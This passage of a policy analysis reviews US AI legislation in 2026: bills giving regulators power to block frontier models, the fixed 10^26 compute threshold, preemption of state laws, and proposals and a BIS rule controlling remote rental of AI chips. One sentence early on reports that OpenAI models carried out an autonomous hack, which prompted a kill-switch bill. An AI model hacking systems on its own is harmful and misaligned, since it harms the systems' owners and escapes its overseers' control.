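Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a similar plan on September 18. According to Mills, their American AI Security Act would give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release, to test whether they could assist cyberattacks or the development of chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This would make the voluntary reviews in Trump's June order mandatory. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced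 a narrower bill in July after OpenAI models carried out an autonomous hack. The bill would require AI systems to have "kill switches", according to his office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*.

### The power to block a model

Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a broader "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under it, the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could also block unsafe models. A duty of care adapts to new technology more easily than a list of required reports, but a company may not know whether it has complied until an official or a court decides.

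In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill differed from the FRONTIER Act in two ways that are important in practice. Outside evaluators would not need a government license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterward.

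Safety advocates called Anthropic's version weaker than the main bill before Congress. Going to court first would have been a strong protection against an order like the one Anthropic received in June, but it would also cause delays in a real emergency, particularly if the evidence were classified. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order seems the better compromise, because a mistaken order would expire on its own and the company could challenge it immediately.

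### A compute threshold fixed in law

Several of these proposals depend on a threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS proposed this threshold in 2024 to catch the next generation of models, but it has missed some of them. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

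Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2026. It would be just as dangerous, but its training compute would have fallen from three times the threshold to a third of the threshold.

Both of Obernolte's proposals would not cover such a model, because their definition does not mention the computing power used for a larger model whose answers help train a smaller one. They do cover developers who build a model in stages, since they add the computing power for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run.

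The FRONTIER Act would probably still apply to Anthropic, because a single model above the 10^26 compute threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But Anthropic's risk plan and release reports would have to cover only its models above the threshold. The spending tiers do not fix this, because they apply only to companies that have already crossed the threshold. A company could spend $10 billion on AI and have no obligations under the bill if it kept every model below 10^26.

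The gap extends to emergency orders. Section 8 applies only to frontier models, so the Secretary could not use it against a dangerous model below the threshold. The limit on other federal powers also protects only frontier models. For models below the threshold, officials would be left with the export control and emergency laws that the bill is supposed to make unnecessary.

Commerce could not correct this by rule. Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it, although the Under Secretary would have to review it every two years. The same subsection requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold where it captures the models that pose catastrophic risk, taking into account progress in algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware may justify a higher threshold, because ordinary models will start to cross the existing one, but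 better algorithms call for a lower threshold, which the bill does not allow.

Critics of Biden's order feared that an agency would extend its reach to small developers without a vote in Congress, and the restriction prevents this. But because Congress has acted so slowly on AI, a threshold that only Congress can lower will be out of date much of the time.

Warner's capability test would cover a dangerous model even if training it took little computing power. Its weakness is that developers can count operations during training but may not know what a model can do until they have tested it thoroughly. Under Warner's bill, a board of government and outside experts would design evaluations to determine which capabilities count, and would revise those evaluations periodically. But the section sets no separate start date for the duty to give the NSA access, so the duty could bind developers before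 the board had produced any tests. Developers could contest the need to register a model, though the bill leaves the procedure to the registry's director.

A more practical rule would attach the duties to the company. Once a developer's total AI spending passed a set level, the rule would cover all its most capable models, whatever each one cost to train. Companies already track this spending, and the FRONTIER Act already defines it. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that a company's overall resources remain a useful measure even when a single training run is not. Such a rule would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, so Congress would need to add a capability test as a second trigger. Congress could also let Commerce lower the compute threshold through the usual public rulemaking, with a statutory floor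 to protect small developers.

### Burdens on developers and the fate of state laws

Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the complaint about burdens by requiring audits only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. But its lowest tier drops the first draft's $50 million revenue requirement, so a startup or nonprofit that trained one model above the threshold would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

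The sharper dispute is over state law. The June draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that this could have displaced three existing state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override state laws.

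The FRONTIER Act would override less state law. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports for frontier AI. States could still protect minors, apply their general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. The sponsors say the override targets the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

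Companies understandably want one national rule, since by March 2026 lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills, by Mills's count. Safety groups fear that Congress will replace working state laws with a weaker federal one. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

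The threshold problem strengthens the case for their last request. California's law also uses 10^26 operations, so overriding it would not by itself remove protections covering models below that threshold. But a state legislature could lower its own threshold next year. If Congress fixed the federal threshold at 10^26 and courts read the override broadly, neither the states nor the Commerce Department could extend these duties to the models that Kaplan described.

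## Proposed statutes on cloud customers and remote access to chips

A law on cloud computing can require providers to identify their customers, require them to report what those customers train, or forbid rentals that the government has not licensed. A bill can do one of these without doing the others, but members of Congress have promoted quite different bills as ways to close the same "loophole".

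The January 2024 cloud proposal under IEEPA mainly required providers to identify customers and report to the government. A provider that had identified a Chinese customer could usually keep serving it. A ban would stop that customer from renting American machines but would give the government no information about the remaining customers. The banned customer might also switch to a foreign provider that the government cannot question.

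In July 2023, Democrat Jeff Jackson and Republican Mike Lawler proposed the CLOUD AI Act, which would have barred Americans from supporting remote use of controlled AI chips by entities in China or Macau. It did not become law.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, proposed the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). It would not require them to look for misuse. Senator Romney's 2024 framework, by contrast, would have made customer screening mandatory.

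### Why renting a chip was not an export

Export controls apply when an item leaves the country or a foreign person receives controlled technology. Someone who rents a chip over a network sends it data and instructions and receives results, but the chip does not move.

BIS adopted this reasoning in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. It reaffirmed the position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, BIS did not consider it an export when a foreign customer ran a program on an American server, provided the customer could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

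A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced AI chip without a license could still rent thousands of them through the cloud. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that Chinese companies could access the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips this way. IAPS estimates that this would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60%.

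BIS could withdraw its opinions, but a court might still find that ECRA does not cover a transaction in which no item moves. Supporters of controls on renting chips therefore want Congress to amend the statute.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Lawler introduced the first version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024. The House passed it that September, but the Senate did not act before that Congress ended. Lawler then introduced a new version, H.R. 2683. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

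The bill adds "remote access" to the activities that ECRA already covers: exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. It makes the same addition to the sections on licenses and penalties. The text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access by four conditions:

- a foreign person gains access to an item under US export jurisdiction;
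- the access runs through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's location;
- the access occurs on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis";
- the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The mental-state condition is awkwardly drafted. Grammatically, it describes the foreign person's access, but a foreign customer would rarely access a rented cluster through negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Negligence makes most sense as a standard for a cloud provider that did not check its customer. If courts applied it to providers, a careless provider could face civil penalties. By its terms, the bill does not lower the mental state needed for a criminal conviction, and only willful violations of ECRA are crimes.

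H.R. 2683 does not require cloud companies to screen their customers. It adds remote access to the matters that ECRA tells the president to control, but only access that the Secretary has found to pose a risk meets the definition. Without such a finding, the Secretary would not have to regulate anything. After one, BIS could require licenses for some rentals and could probably attach identity checks and record keeping to them. Providers would also start checking customers themselves, because they could not otherwise tell which ones needed a license.

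Supporting the bill in the floor debate, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, argued that a company that cannot buy a chip should not be able to rent it. Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat also in support, pointed out that existing law did not explicitly cover remote access. Amo also blamed Trump for rescinding Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, without replacing it. Both members' arguments support giving BIS power over remote access, but the bill would not require the administration to use that power, so it would not resolve Amo's complaint about inaction.

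The definition is also broader than one of the bill's cosponsors described. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, told the House that it covered persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The printed text covers "a foreign person" from any country, so Commerce could use it against a customer in France. Before issuing rules, the Secretary would have to tell the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees what risk the rules addressed, how they addressed it and how they might affect the economy. The committees could not block the rules.

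### The narrower Senate bill

The Senate version, S. 3519, limits remote access in three ways that the House text does not, as IAPS explains:

| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and persons tied to China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, the list of specifically controlled goods, software and technology |
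| Services | Any network connection | Only infrastructure as a service |

IAPS supports the limit on items but considers the limit on services too narrow. With platform as a service, the provider supplies both servers and tools for building software, including AI training tools. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese developer that could not rent servers alone could still train the same model on the same chips through a managed platform. IAPS would therefore add platforms to the definition and expressly include services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

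This change would fix the main weakness of the Senate bill, but the word "operate" could also cover the many customers of managed platforms who only run a model that somebody else trained. Congress would need to decide whether it wants BIS to license that use too.

The House bill raises the same question on a larger scale, because it appears to cover software as a service, in which a customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot, over the internet. IAPS notes that this could give BIS clear authority over foreign access to American AI models, which Commerce lacked when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. IAPS sees a chance for Congress to define what BIS may and may not do with that authority, but H.R. 2683 sets no such limits. The bill would also strengthen the export controls that officials could use to avoid the FRONTIER Act's safeguards on orders against models.

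### The route through the defense bill

The Remote Access Security Act gained support in November 2026, when Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The US government suspects Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips, and the press had reported a relationship between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) listed the act among at least four chip bills that lawmakers were urging Congress to pass. Another, the Chip Security Act, would make companies track where advanced chips are. This would help against smuggling but would not show who was using a chip remotely.

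Republicans wanted to attach new chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, then said that the defense bill included export control legislation from Senators McCormick, Cotton and Ricketts, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). It is still unclear whether the final defense bill will include the Remote Access Security Act, and in which version.

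### The November 2026 rule on exported chips

BIS put an interim final rule into effect on November 19, 2026, without waiting for Congress. Such a rule binds companies immediately while the agency takes comments, in this case until January 19, 2027. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and that it was meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions through data centers in third countries.

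The rule controls the chips rather than declaring that renting them is an export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS could do this under the existing ECRA because chips going into a foreign data center cross a border or change hands.

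"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

- TPP of one H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H200s needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

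This agrees with a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026), which gives the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so its threshold is around 333 chips.

A cluster of 758 H200s would fill about 95 standard eight-chip servers, which is small by the standards of frontier AI. The chips could perform at most 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, they would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2024 reporting proposal. The November rule therefore affects rentals far too small to train a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time, although such a cluster could still adapt existing models or run them for many users.

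BIS also now requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. Shipments are excluded if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but exporters must report them.

Trade lawyers at Morrison Foerster identify how BIS adds up computing power as a key issue for comments. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share resources and balance work among them, so an operator with many sites must work out which of them count together. It may also have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The rule also applies when a data center changes its use after the chips have arrived, even if its operator took no part in the export.

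A chip seller's liability depends on what it knows about its customer's customers, and under the export regulations "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Sellers therefore have good reason to ask data centers where their largest tenants and those tenants' parent companies are based. This amounts to private customer screening, but nobody has to send the results to the government.

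Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Those assertions are hard to reconcile with the advisory opinions that cloud companies had relied on since 2009. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position but does not entirely overturn it.

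### The same cluster in Malaysia and in Texas

Suppose a developer headquartered in China rents 2,000 H200s from an American cloud company to train an AI model. The chips' combined TPP is about 31.7 million, well above the threshold. The developer first uses a data center in Malaysia and then moves to an identical one in Texas.

| | Cluster in Malaysia | Cluster in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 IEEPA proposal | The provider verifies the customer's identity and reports the training run if the model meets Commerce's technical conditions. No license. | The same. |
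| November 2026 rule | The chips need a license to go to the data center for this use. If they are already there, the change of use needs one. | No license, because the chips are not exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. |
| House bill, H.R. 2683 | Nothing at first. After a finding of risk, BIS could require a license for the rental itself. | The same. |

The Malaysian rental now faces a strict control, while the Texas rental faces none under the November rule. A Chinese developer that cannot get a license for Malaysia therefore has a reason to rent in the United States instead. This follows from BIS's decision to aim the rule at third countries, but it is odd for a policy meant to limit what Chinese developers can train. American officials could at least inspect the Texas data center or subpoena its records more easily than the Malaysian one's.

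If the provider in Malaysia were a Malaysian company using its own servers, the 2024 proposal would not apply, since it covered American providers and their resellers. The November rule would still apply, because its coverage depends on the chips rather than the provider.

The House bill has a different gap. If the Chinese developer rented the Texas cluster through a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware, the definition might not cover the rental, because ECRA treats a company organized under American law as a US person. The November rule avoids this problem because its test is based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Congress could copy that test into the bill.

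Even after the November rule, the Remote Access Security Act would add authority over rentals inside the United States. It would also let BIS license the rental itself, without tying the control to an export or transfer of chips. For clusters already abroad, this would be a firmer legal basis than a threat to restrict future shipments. The Act would also make a lawsuit over whether ECRA covers remote access much harder to win.

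The bill would not replace the 2024 proposal. Neither version requires providers to identify every foreign customer or to report foreign training runs, and neither covers American customers. If Congress wants those requirements in statute, it has to write them separately. The Senate's list of countries, with the IAPS change on platforms and a parent-company test, would be a better starting point than the House text because it would cover chip rentals without giving Commerce open-ended power over foreign use of American software.
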